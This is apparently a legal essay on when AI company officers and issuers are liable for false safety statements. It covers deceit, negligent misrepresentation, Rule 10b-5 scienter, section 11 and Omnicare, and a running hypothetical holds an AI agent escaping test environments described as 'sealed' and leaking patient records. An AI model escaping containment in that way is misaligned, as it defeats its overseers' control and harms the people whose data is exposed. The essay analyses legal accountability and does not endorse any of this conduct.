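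The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas relied on *Derry* and both Restatements to hold that scienter under the False Claims Act depends on what defendants believed when they submitted their claims. He imagined a road sign that says "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". If a police officer has told a driver that anything over 50 mph is unreasonable, the driver can't defend going 80 by saying that someone else might have read the sign differently.

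Other companies had been relying on the same defense. Four days after the decision, prosecutors in a case against the insurer Cigna argued in the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) that the decision ruled out one of Cigna's main arguments. An AI company would face the same difficulty if Officer A understood "sealed" to mean cut off from the internet, knew that the environments weren't, and lawyers later found a narrower technical meaning for the word.

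*SuperValu* also applies to partial belief, because the act covers recklessness as well as knowledge. Someone who thinks a claim is probably true but sees a one-in-three chance that it is false could therefore be liable. Thomas left open whether a defendant could also be liable for missing a risk so obvious that anyone should have seen it, which is related to severe recklessness in securities law. Otherwise the decision helps people like D, because a court that asks what the defendant believed must also accept a sincere belief that few others would share.

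The whistleblowers have not won any money so far. In March 2025, a jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but that these had caused the government no damage, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *No Cause for Concern* (2025). The trial judge refused a new trial that autumn, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in March 2026.

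### Honest by whose standards?

English law excuses people who are sincerely wrong about the facts, but not people who are sincerely wrong about whether their own behavior is honest. Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won about £7.7 million from a London casino at Punto Banco, a form of baccarat. He pretended to be superstitious to get the croupier to turn certain cards around, which let him recognize high-value cards from slight differences in the pattern on their backs. The casino refused to pay. The trial judge accepted that Ivey sincerely believed he had not cheated.

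In *Ivey v Genting* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that a gambler had cheated even though he sincerely believed he had not. The court also abandoned a test used in English criminal courts since 1982, which allowed jurors to find a defendant dishonest only if he realized that ordinary honest people would consider his conduct dishonest. Lord Hughes objected that under this test, the more warped a defendant's standards were, the better his chance of acquittal. He added that our capacity to persuade ourselves that our conduct is excusable "knows few bounds".

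E-Law Resources' *Ivey v Genting Casinos* quotes the test that replaced the 1982 test of dishonesty. A court first establishes what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts. The belief must be genuine but need not be reasonable, although an unreasonable belief is harder to credit. The court then asks whether the conduct, given that belief, was honest by the standards of ordinary decent people. The judges who created the 1982 test wanted to protect a visitor who gets off a bus without paying because public transport is free in his own country. Hughes answered that this visitor is honest by ordinary standards anyway, because he genuinely believes the bus is free.

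D is in the visitor's position because D believed that the environments were sealed. C is more like Ivey if C knew the evidence was thin but thought that everyone in the industry exaggerates, or that a safety-minded company has to exaggerate to beat less careful rivals. Neither excuse would help C under the new test.

The two kinds of mistake can be hard to separate. D might have thought that 6 unusual connections in 400 runs were few enough to call the environments "sealed". Wilde reasoned similarly when he testified that the tramway "practically and substantially" had the right to use steam, and the Lords accepted that as an honest belief. A modern jury might think that D knew the facts and chose to overstate them. English courts apply the *Ivey* test where dishonesty is a separate requirement, as it is under the Fraud Act 2006, but they still apply *Derry* to deceit.

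### When carelessness is enough

D is at greater risk from a claim for negligent misrepresentation, where honest belief is no defense. Under section 552 of the Second Restatement, a business that supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions is liable for the financial losses they suffer by justifiably relying on it, if the business did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it. A jury could easily find that D should have asked an engineer about the log.

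But few people can bring this claim. The speaker must have intended to guide the victim or a limited group that includes the victim, or known that the recipient would pass the information on to them. The loss must also come from the transaction the speaker had in mind or one much like it. If the AI company sent its safety statement to a hospital that was negotiating to buy its agents, the hospital would probably qualify, but an investor who found the statement on the company's website probably would not. Some states are stricter. Illinois courts generally allow the claim only against those in the business of supplying information, which would exclude most companies that sell a product.

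Section 552 makes an exception for speakers under a public duty to provide information, who can be liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect. That could help plaintiffs as more states require AI companies to publish safety information, though a court would first have to decide whom those laws protect.

The usual limits come from a fear of ruinous liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), auditors had certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was actually insolvent, and a lender relied on them. Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge of New York's highest court, rejected the lender's negligence claim because careless auditors might otherwise face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He sent the fraud claim to a new trial because jurors could find that the auditors had vouched for something they knew nothing about. So a plaintiff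 who can show that an officer was like C and not like D may gain a right to sue that they would otherwise lack.

English law has similar limits. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors owed no duty of care to investors who bought shares relying on a company's published accounts. A customer who signs a contract with the company that misled it is better protected, because under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 the company must prove that it had reasonable grounds for believing what it said. D's reading of the log would therefore have to be reasonable as well as sincere.

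### Who believed the statement?

Even someone proven to have lied is not liable for deceit to people whom the lie did not influence. The American rule also requires that reliance on the lie be reasonable, a requirement Gergen traces to a reform meant to hinder swindlers.

Deceit once required that the speaker meant the particular victim to rely on the lie. In a Michigan case from 1928, company officers published false financial information to sell bonds. People who relied on the same information when they bought the company's stock lost their suit, because the officers had meant to fool only the bond buyers. Reformers therefore extended liability to any victim whose reliance the speaker had reason to expect.

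But the old rule had also explained why customers usually couldn't sue over puffery, because a salesman who calls a car the best in the world doesn't usually expect anyone to take him literally. Once his intention no longer mattered, judges needed another reason to reject such lawsuits, and they decided that believing him was unreasonable. They later applied the same reasoning to more serious falsehoods. One court held that a woman had been unreasonable to rely on her fiancé's valuation of her engagement ring.

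Under the reform, buyers whom the company never had in mind may be able to sue over a published safety statement, but a judge who finds their reliance unreasonable can dismiss the case at the outset. That might happen to a hospital that never inspected the test logs, though it had a right to. Gergen concedes that most claims based on unreasonable reliance would still fail under the older rule, but the plaintiffs would get a chance to demand documents first. An outsider could hardly tell C from D without the log and the officers' emails.

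An escaped agent might put a patient's medical records online. If the patient had never heard of the safety statement, they did not rely on it, so they have no claim in deceit under either version of the rule, even against Officer A.

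## What must investors prove about an executive's state of mind?

Investors are better placed to sue over the safety statement than the patient whose medical records the escaped agent put online. If the AI company's shares trade on a stock exchange and their price falls when the escape becomes public, shareholders can sue even if they never read the statement.

Investors would usually sue under Rule 10b-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule forbids false statements of material fact, and omissions that make other statements misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. In *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), a case about driverless taxis, Judge Shalina Kumar listed what investors must show: a material misstatement or omission, scienter, a connection with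 the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, economic loss, and a causal link between the misstatement and the loss.

Investors can prove reliance more easily here than in deceit. Courts presume that the price of a widely traded stock reflects what the company has said publicly, so anyone who buys at that price relies on the statements indirectly. The statements also need only a loose connection to a securities purchase. After a crash in San Francisco, the driverless-taxi company Cruise misled reporters about what its car had done. The remarks were not about the stock of General Motors (GM), Cruise's majority owner, but Kumar let GM's shareholders sue Cruise over them because analysts would have used them to value GM. Statements on an AI company's safety page could probably meet the same test.

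### How careless is too careless?

The accounting firm Ernst & Ernst audited a small Chicago brokerage from 1946 to 1967. The brokerage's president persuaded customers to put money into special accounts that didn't exist, and he hid the fraud by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers sued the auditors for negligence, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered the mail rule, and disclaimed any charge of fraud. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5 does not cover negligence, because section 10(b) uses words like "manipulative" that imply intentional wrongdoing.

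The justices still haven't decided whether recklessness is enough, but the appeals courts have all accepted some form of it. Many use the Seventh Circuit's definition from *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical* (1977), now often called severe recklessness. Under a later version quoted in USLegal's *Recklessness Law and Legal Definition*, the conduct must go beyond even inexcusable negligence to "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care". It must also create a danger of misleading investors that is either known to the speaker or "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it".

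It isn't clear whether an obvious danger is enough by itself to prove recklessness, or is only evidence that the speaker noticed it. The Ninth Circuit leans towards treating it only as evidence. It requires "deliberate recklessness", which must reflect "some degree of intentional or conscious misconduct", according to *Securities Knowingly and Recklessly*, part of the commentary on its model jury instructions. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan and Ohio, asks whether the danger was so obvious that any reasonable person would have known of it. But it also calls recklessness "akin to conscious disregard" and usually looks for several red flags.

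This difference matters most for Officer D, who saw the six unexplained connections and sincerely explained them away. A judge in Detroit might hold D reckless if the judge thought any reasonable officer would have seen the danger, but a judge in San Francisco should not if D really had no doubt. Officer B is an easier case in either city. FindLaw's *Split Widens on Scienter Pleading Standard Under the PSLRA* reports that the Third Circuit kept recklessness as a basis for liability partly to discourage "deliberate ignorance".

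### Proving a state of mind before seeing the documents

In most civil cases, plaintiffs make fairly general allegations and then demand documents from the other side through discovery. In 1995, Congress changed this for private securities suits because it believed lawyers were filing weak cases to extract settlements. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, investors must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and allege specific facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter. Discovery normally stops until the judge decides whether the complaint is good enough. Investors therefore have to describe what executives knew before they can read the executives' emails, so they depend on leaks, former employees, journalists and government investigations.

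Congress didn't define a strong inference, and the Harvard Law Review's *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007) describes the result as "disarray" among the appeals courts. The Supreme Court settled the main disagreement in a case about Tellabs, a maker of fiber-optic equipment. Investors said its chief executive, Richard Notebaert, had assured them of strong demand while sales of the main product were falling and the product's replacement wasn't ready. The stock fell from a high of $67 to $15.87 the day after the company admitted how far demand had dropped. The trial judge dismissed the complaint twice, the second time after the investors had added 27 confidential sources. The Seventh Circuit revived the complaint because a reasonable person *could* infer that Notebaert had meant to deceive.

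In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected that test as too easy to meet. A judge must read the allegations together, consider innocent explanations, and let the case continue only if the inference of scienter is "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference". A case can therefore continue when the guilty and innocent explanations are equally plausible.

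Justice Antonin Scalia would have required more. If someone stole a jade falcon from a room that only A and B could enter, he asked, would anyone say there was a "strong inference" that B was the thief? He had a point about ordinary English, but investors at this stage haven't seen the other side's files, which is a fair reason to let their case proceed when guilty and innocent explanations are equally likely. At trial, they have to show that scienter is more likely than not.

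### Three officers and one memo

Suppose a journalist reveals that an agent escaped from test environments that an AI company had called "sealed", and the stock drops 10%. The investors who sue have no source inside the company, so they can allege only that the claim was false, that testing was central to the business, and that the officer who approved the claim wanted to release the model on time. All of that would also be true of Officer E, who investigated carefully and was wrong. The most natural inference is that the officer believed the environments were sealed. A judge would probably dismiss the case before the investors could see the log, whether the officer was B, C or D.

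Now suppose a leaked memo shows that, a week before the company published the statement, the head of testing told the officer that nobody could explain the six outside connections, that an agent might have reached the internet, and that an audit would start on Monday.

If the officer is B, the investors can point to both the memo and the canceled audit. B may say that the audit looked pointless, but that is hard to believe when, according to the memo, nobody could explain the connections. The case against B should survive. The case against C probably should too, because C had a specific warning and still published the claim without qualification.

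The complaint against D would be nearly the same as the one against C. The memo proves what D read but not what D concluded from it. D's explanation, a logging fault, would be more plausible if the memo had mentioned forty earlier faults of the same kind. Without such a record, a judge can't tell the two officers apart at this stage, and D would have to give the investors the emails that might show D was sincere.

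An invented example shows how much depends on the leak. Suppose 100 officers made safety claims that turned out to be false, and 20 of them knew or were severely reckless while 80 were honestly mistaken. If 80% of the guilty officers and 20% of the honest ones had received such a memo, it would have gone to 16 of each. An officer who received it is then as likely to be guilty as honest, which is just enough under *Tellabs* but not under Scalia's test, and not at trial without more evidence. If only one memo in four leaks, investors can survive a motion to dismiss against 4 of the 20 guilty officers, and against 4 honest ones too. Judges don't calculate like this, and real memos vary in how damaging they are. But a company's ability to keep its papers secret could easily matter more at this stage than whether its officers were honest.

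### What did the Cruise executives know?

Kumar had to make this comparison for six executives. GM and Cruise had told investors that Cruise's cars had "Level 4" autonomy. Under an engineering standard, a Level 4 system does all the driving within its permitted conditions and brings itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that remote staff directed the cars 2–4% of the time and that cars often stalled in traffic until employees retrieved them. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

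In March 2025, Kumar found that the investors had adequately alleged the Level 4 claim was false. She then considered each person's scienter separately.

| Executive | What the investors alleged about their knowledge | Result on "Level 4" |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive | Calls "almost every night" about stranded cars; monthly figures on remote operators | Survived |
| Wayne West, Cruise's operating chief | The same monthly figures; briefings on the most serious safety risks | Survived |
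| Daniel Ammann, Vogt's predecessor | Weekly talks with GM's chief executive; no link to the relevant data | Dismissed |
| Mary Barra, GM's chief executive and chair of Cruise's board | Quarterly reports and general updates on safety and technology | Dismissed |
| Paul Jacobson, GM's finance chief | Public praise and close interest in the technology | Dismissed |
| Doug Parks, a GM executive vice president | Public praise, then resignation soon after the recall | Dismissed |

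Vogt's lawyers attributed his statements to optimism in a fast-moving industry. Kumar thought it would be "naïve" to accept this, given how many warnings Vogt had allegedly received. Her reasoning would help investors who sue an officer like C. It could also count against an officer like D, since a person can sincerely explain away many warnings.

The investors also made a core-operations argument, in which plaintiffs ask a judge to infer that executives know the important facts about the most important parts of their business. The argument failed against Barra even though Cruise was valued at about $30 billion, more than half of GM's own market value. Cruise's importance gave her a reason to follow its progress, but nothing in the complaint suggested that she had seen the figures on remote operators or failed stops.

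An executive who reads the detailed reports is therefore easier to sue than one who leaves them to subordinates. The investors did not allege that Barra avoided the figures, and a chief executive of a large company can't read everything. But an AI executive who would rather not know has a reason to avoid such reports. If investors could show that an executive had asked to be left off the monthly report, they could argue that the request was a refusal "to investigate the doubtful", which the Sixth Circuit treats as a sign of recklessness.

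Most of the details about Vogt and West came from confidential witnesses, usually former employees whom a complaint identifies only by job. The Cruise witnesses named specific databases and reports and said who received them. A witness for Tesla investors said the Autopilot department "absolutely" knew Elon Musk was exaggerating what the company's cars could do. *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025), a review by defense lawyers in Law360, reports that a California judge found this too vague. Kumar distinguished the Tesla case because those investors had not described any document that would have shown Musk the software fell short. In the GitLab case, three former employees complained about the company's AI, but *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) notes that they couldn't name one feature that underperformed.

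Evidence of motive can strengthen an inference of scienter. In *Tellabs*, the Supreme Court said that personal financial gain may weigh heavily, but that investors don't have to allege a motive. Appeals courts differ on how much motive proves. The Eleventh Circuit has held that motive and opportunity alone are never enough. Judges generally discount motives that all executives share, such as wanting a higher stock price.

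They are right to be cautious, because a motive to lie is also a motive to believe. C and D both wanted to avoid delay. Unusual stock sales are better evidence, since an executive who sincerely expects success has less reason to sell. (Economists who study executive optimism use much the same clue.)

Investors also objected to Barra's claim that Cruise's cars were already safer than a human driver. Kumar dismissed that part of the case without ruling on Barra's state of mind. The complaint described erratic driving by Cruise's cars but gave no comparable figures for human drivers, who also drive erratically. Investors would have the same trouble challenging a claim that one company's AI models are safer than its rivals', unless they had test results for both.

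Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, read the ruling differently. They think "fully driverless" and "Level 4" meant essentially the same thing, and that "Level 4" caused more trouble because it was a technical phrase the judge couldn't evaluate. They expect companies to respond with vaguer language, which they call unfortunate. That would be bad for safety claims, but I doubt the ruling supports their reading.

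Kumar dismissed most of the "fully driverless" claims because GM and Cruise had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant no safety driver in the car, and had disclosed that remote staff helped. But she found that investors could reasonably take Ammann's statement that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop" to mean no human help at all. The claim over that statement failed only because the investors couldn't show what he knew.

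The case against GM itself ended in February 2026, when Kumar reconsidered and dismissed the remaining claims, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit* (Kim, 2026) reported that investors were asking in late May to proceed as a class.

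### Whose knowledge belongs to the company?

Investors usually sue the company as well, since it has more money than its officers. A company has no mind, so a court has to decide whose state of mind counts. Suppose an engineer knows about the six connections but never sees the safety statement, while a communications officer who has never heard of the log writes the word "sealed" in good faith. If the court combines what the engineer knew with what the officer wrote, it will find a fraud that no person committed. If it refuses to combine them, a company can protect itself by keeping bad news from the people who write its statements.

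As a compromise, the Sixth Circuit counts the state of mind of anyone who made, approved or supplied information for the statement, and of any senior manager who recklessly disregarded or tolerated the falsehood. Cruise therefore had scienter through Vogt and West, but GM did not, because the claims against its three executives had failed. For the AI company, an engineer who knowingly gave the communications officer false information would be enough to establish scienter, but one who simply wasn't asked would not.

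In extreme cases, the Seventh Circuit also lets investors rely on the inference that someone senior knew a statement was false, even if they can't name that person. When *Tellabs* came back from the Supreme Court, Judge Richard Posner imagined GM announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Somebody senior enough to approve that announcement must have known it was false. An AI company that claimed to test every model before release, and had tested none, would be in a similar position. Senior people could much more easily miss six odd connections in 400 runs.

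### Other rulings on AI claims

Upstart, an online lender, told investors that its AI model had a "significant advantage" over traditional FICO credit scores and could respond "very dynamically to macroeconomic changes". Investors sued in 2022, after interest rates rose and its business suffered. *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026) reports that an Ohio federal court found these statements specific enough to be actionable, because investors alleged that the model lacked the advantages the company described. The judge let part of the case continue in 2023 and certified a class in March 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. A different investor sued in April 2026, alleging that a newer model overreacted to bad economic signals and turned away too many borrowers, according to Bloomberg Government's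 *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026).

GigaCloud, which runs an online marketplace and its logistics, said it used complex AI software. Nine former employees who had worked on its logistics systems described manual calculations and at least 100 IT workers. In January 2025, a New York federal judge let the claim over the AI statement go ahead but dismissed those over vaguer boasts about the company's technology, according to Jacobsen and Liu's *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* (2026). Employees like these are good witnesses to whether a statement was false, but they may know very little about what the chief executive believed.

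The most recent of these rulings concerns an omission by CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna. CVS credited its results to factors such as "strong underlying performance", but investors say much of its profit came from using AI and advance-approval rules to deny claims improperly. CVS blamed trends that affected all insurers after the pandemic, according to Mealey's *Insurer Says COVID Fallout, Not AI Scheme, Behind Securities’ Class Allegations* (2025).

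In August 2026, Judge Margaret Garnett allowed part of the case to continue. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* says the surviving claims concern "actionable half-truths", meaning statements that mislead because of what they leave out. BFA (2026), a law firm for the investors, quotes her as saying the advance-approval and AI programs saved "a whopping $1.1 billion". Senior managers would find it hard to say they hadn't noticed a sum that large, whereas no comparable figure in the accounts would alert them to a leaking test environment.

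Tesla won in the Ninth Circuit in December 2025. The judges thought the company's warnings about "highly complex" technology undermined any inference that Musk had been dishonest about when full self-driving would arrive. Predictions also have their own statutory safe harbor. The judges' reasoning is weaker for claims about the present. Officer C could warn that AI is complex and still know that nobody had checked whether the environments were sealed.

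A suit against Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, comes closest to a dispute over an AI lab's safety statement. According to DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025), investors allege that Evolv advertised independent testing of its scanners while manipulating the results and helping to shape the report. If investors can prove something like that, scienter should be fairly easy to establish, because people who alter a tester's findings know they did it.

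AI-related securities class actions are still few. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* (2026), an article by investors' lawyers, cites the consultancy Cornerstone Research's counts of 7 such suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The article says courts dismiss these cases less often than other securities suits, but gives no rate. The defense lawyers who reviewed the Tesla ruling also examined all nine decisions on motions to dismiss in AI cases filed between January 2023 and June 2025. They found that defendants won at least partly in all nine, and that AI cases were no more likely than average to survive. The partial wins include GM and GigaCloud, where investors kept some of their claims. Nine decisions are too few to settle the disagreement.

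### When the SEC needs only carelessness

The SEC doesn't face most of these obstacles. It can subpoena a company's records before it sues, it doesn't have to prove that anybody relied on a statement or lost money, and the strong-inference rule applies only to private suits.

The SEC can also bring some charges without proving scienter. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Act of 1933, but not under sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3). Section 17(a)(2) forbids obtaining money or property through a false or misleading statement of material fact when offering or selling securities. Section 17(a)(3) forbids practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer. Negligence is enough for both. Investors can also sue without proving scienter under section 11 of the same act, but only over errors in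 the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public.

The SEC has used these powers against "AI washing", its term for exaggerated claims about using AI. In March 2024 it charged two investment advisers with making false statements about their use of AI, and both settled. Christie and Manningham quote Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, who said that companies claiming to use AI need to ensure that their representations "are not false or misleading". In January 2025, the agency used section 17(a)(2) against Presto Automation, whose voice system took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the system removed the need for human order-taking, when people were helping with most orders.

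Officer D faces more risk under section 17(a)(2) than under Rule 10b-5. If the company used the claim about sealed environments to sell shares, the SEC could accept that D sincerely believed it and still argue that D had been careless. The penalties would probably be modest, because the largest civil fines require fraud or at least reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement. Private investors generally can't sue under section 17(a), so they would still have to show that D was severely reckless.

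## When can a sincerely held opinion about safety be misleading?

Private investors do have one claim that doesn't depend on scienter. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares covered by a registration statement can sue if the statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or misled readers by omitting one.

### Who pays for an honest mistake?

Section 11 makes the company strictly liable. Suppose the AI company wrote in its registration statement that it tests its agents in sealed environments, and one of the environments leaked. Buyers could recover even if the sentence was approved by Officer E, who investigated carefully and was wrong.

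The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* also lets buyers sue individuals, including everyone who signed the document, every director, the underwriters (the banks that help sell the shares), and experts such as accountants and engineers for the parts they certified. Unlike the company, these people have a due diligence defense. A director escapes liability by proving that, after a reasonable investigation, he had reasonable grounds to believe the statements were true and did believe them. The standard is the care of "a prudent man in the management of his own property". For a part that an outside expert certified, directors need only prove that they did not believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to believe so.

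If E were a director, E could probably prove due diligence, but D probably couldn't, because D settled on an innocent explanation of the log without having an engineer check it. For individuals, section 11 therefore works much like a negligence rule, except that the defendant has the burden of proof.

Congress limited what buyers can recover. Suppose the company sells its shares at $50, an investor later buys one for $60, and it is worth $40 when the investor sues. The investor can recover at most $10, because the calculation ignores anything paid above the offering price. If the company proves that $4 of that loss had other causes, the investor gets $6. Buyers must also sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood or should have, and no later than three years after the offering. That deadline could matter for AI companies, since a weakness in a safeguard may go undiscovered for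 years.

Nor can a buyer use section 11 against a claim on the company's safety page or in an interview.

### The pharmacy that believed it obeyed the law

A company's lawyers may try to soften this strict rule by putting "we believe" in front of a claim. The Supreme Court decided how much protection those words give in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015).

Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing home residents. In a registration statement, it told investors it believed that its contracts and pharmacy practices complied with federal and state law, and that its contracts with drug manufacturers were "legally and economically valid arrangements" that helped patients. Near these statements, it mentioned that some states had taken action against manufacturers for paying pharmacies, and that the federal government had "significant concerns" about some manufacturers' rebates.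 The government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers.

Pension funds that had bought shares in the offering sued under section 11. They said they were not alleging fraud, so nobody disputed that Omnicare had believed what it wrote. The trial judge dismissed the case because the funds hadn't alleged that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. The Sixth Circuit revived it, reasoning that an opinion counts as a false statement if it turns out to be wrong.

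The Supreme Court thought both courts had used the wrong standard. Justice Kagan wrote that "the coffee is hot" expresses certainty, while "I think the coffee is hot" does not, so a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves mistaken. But an opinion can still create liability in three ways, which she illustrated with a chief executive who says she believes her company's TVs have the highest resolution on the market:

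- She doesn't hold the opinion, because she knows that her TVs rank second.
- She includes a false fact, for example by saying that she believes it *because* the company uses a patented technology, when it doesn't.
- She leaves out facts about the basis for her opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would infer from it. She may never have looked at her competitors' specifications, or may have just heard from analysts that a rival's TV is better.

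The third way is by omission, which can happen even if the speaker is sincere. Kagan's main example was close to Omnicare's own words. "We believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead investors if the company had not consulted a lawyer, if its lawyers had advised the opposite, or if it knew that the federal government disagreed. Investors expect such an opinion to be sincere, and also expect that it "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time".

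### One doubtful lawyer is not enough

Kagan limited this rule. Suppose six senior attorneys approve a practice and one junior attorney doubts that it is legal. The company can state its belief that the practice is legal without mentioning the doubt, even if the junior attorney turns out to be right, because investors understand that people often form opinions by weighing conflicting facts.

A court must also read the opinion together with the hedges and disclaimers around it and consider the customs of the industry. A specific opinion implies more checking than a vague one. If an executive says she believes there are 1.3 million TVs in the warehouse, somebody has presumably counted them. That is less likely if she says only that she believes the company has enough to meet demand. Investors can't simply allege that the company lacked reasonable grounds for its opinion. They have to identify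 a particular fact that it left out, which Kagan called "no small task".

Omnicare argued that companies would stop sharing useful opinions. Kagan replied that they have strong commercial reasons to keep sharing them, and that they can protect themselves by explaining the basis for an opinion or admitting how tentative it is. The justices sent the case back for a lower court to consider the funds' most specific allegation, that an attorney had warned Omnicare that one contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability under the kickback laws. The warning's importance would depend partly on the attorney's seniority and expertise and on what other legal advice Omnicare had.

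Justice Scalia agreed that the case should go back but thought the majority inferred far too much from "we believe", since a director might think the company's conduct is lawful because of past experience, industry practice or advice from regulators, without any special legal investigation. He also disagreed with the majority about who decides how much investigation is enough. He argued that a customer who relies on a jeweler's opinion of a diamond also relies on the jeweler to decide how closely to look. If the jeweler honestly thinks a glance is enough, he may be incompetent, but he hasn't misled the customer.

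This disagreement matters for Officer D, who honestly thought that reading the log was enough. Under Scalia's approach, D's opinion would not be misleading. The majority would instead judge it by the investor's reasonable expectations. Kagan answered Scalia that a company knows much more about its business than investors do, and that Congress removed the need to prove intent when it wrote section 11. Hers seems the better reading of the statute. But Scalia's objection has some force for AI safety, because ordinary investors have little idea how much testing a model needs. And if investors' expectations depend on industry custom, poor testing by every AI company would lower the standard.

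SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions* notes that the phrase "reasonable basis" appears six times in Scalia's opinion and never in the majority's. Under the majority's rule, a company can therefore publish a poorly supported opinion as long as it tells investors how weak the support is.

### Does the rule apply to Rule 10b-5?

*Omnicare* was a section 11 case, but lower courts soon applied it to Rule 10b-5 as well. The best-known early example is *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. The investors held securities whose value depended partly on whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Lemtrada, a drug for multiple sclerosis. The drug company Sanofi was publicly optimistic about approval but, according to Mondaq's *Tongue v. Sanofi*, did not mention that the FDA had doubts about its single-blind trials, in which more of the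 people involved know who is getting the drug than in double-blind trials.

The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Tongue v. Sanofi*. JD Supra's *Second Circuit Affirms District Court in Tongue v. Sanofi* reports that the judges saw no serious conflict between the FDA's interim concerns and Sanofi's optimism, and thought such sophisticated investors could not have been misled. An AI company could make a similar argument if an outside evaluator had criticized the design of its tests but reached no conclusion about its safeguards.

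Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Applying Omnicare* notes that the court expressly extended the *Omnicare* rule to Rule 10b-5, and *Second Circuit Applies Omnicare Framework*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, adds that many trial courts had done the same. Haynes Boone called the decision a victory for companies because it showed how hard it is to plead a misleading omission.

The extension doesn't help investors much against someone like D, because they would still have to prove scienter. A judge could find that D's opinion misled investors and still dismiss the case because D was not severely reckless.

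### "We believe our safeguards are adequate"

If the hypothetical company wrote in a registration statement that it believes its sealed environments keep the public safe, the word "believes" would not protect it, because the sentence also states as fact that the environments are sealed, and they are not. A careful lawyer would probably shorten the claim to "We believe our safeguards are adequate". Buyers who could not show that the company disbelieved this would then have to show that it left out facts that made the statement misleading.

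Investors would have the strongest case if the company had run no tests. That would be very close to calling its conduct lawful without asking a lawyer. Investors would surely expect a company that sells AI agents to have tested its safeguards before calling them adequate. The case would be harder if the company had run a few poor tests, because "adequate" is vague. "We believe our safeguards stop 99% of escape attempts" would imply much more testing.

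Disagreement within the company's test team could make the opinion misleading, depending on who disagreed and why. One doubtful tester out of seven is much like the junior attorney. If the head of testing and most of the team had said that the safeguards were inadequate, the company would be more like one that ignores its lawyers' advice. *Omnicare* gives less guidance on intermediate cases, such as an evenly split team, or one dissenter who is the company's only expert on how agents escape.

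Failing to disclose that the company refused access to an outside evaluator is the weakest of these omissions on its own. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" doesn't clearly imply that an outsider checked them, and the company may have refused access to protect trade secrets. The omission would matter more if outside testing were normal in the industry, if the company praised outside testing elsewhere in the document, or if it shut the evaluator out after seeing worrying early results. Buyers wouldn't have to prove that the company was afraid of what the evaluator might find.

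Suppose D approved the sentence after explaining away the six outside connections, and the company did not tell investors about them. The company could argue that the connections are like the junior attorney's doubt, a contrary fact that investors should expect. That argument might succeed if the log were all the company had. It would be much weaker if D had also received the memo from the head of testing, because investors who read that the safeguards were adequate would not expect the company to have such a warning.

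If the buyers won that argument, D's sincerity would not protect the company from liability. Most investors can't use the negligence rules that might make D liable, so a misleading omission under section 11 is the first ground discussed so far that could let them recover over an opinion D sincerely held. They would have to prove what the company knew and what it had checked, but not D's state of mind. D would be personally liable only if D had signed the registration statement or was in another group that buyers can sue.

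The same rule would protect Officer E's company. E's opinion was also wrong, but E had done the checking investors would expect, so the opinion did not mislead them about its basis.

Section 11 may also make it easier to decide whose knowledge counts. Kagan referred to information in the *issuer's* possession, which suggests that an engineer's log could count even if the person who wrote "adequate" had never seen it. She did not say how junior an employee can be before information they hold no longer counts as the issuer's.

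As with deceit, the company could avoid the problem by disclosing the six connections, but it would have no duty under section 11 to find the leak.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic, a leading AI company, has now made statements that section 11 covers. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026, ahead of its first public share offering. The registration statement took effect on November 18, and the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each that day, with trading due to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, put the offering at $81 billion and the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Buyers who found a material falsehood in the registration statement would have until about November 2029 to sue. The statutory safe harbor for predictions doesn't apply to a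 first offering.

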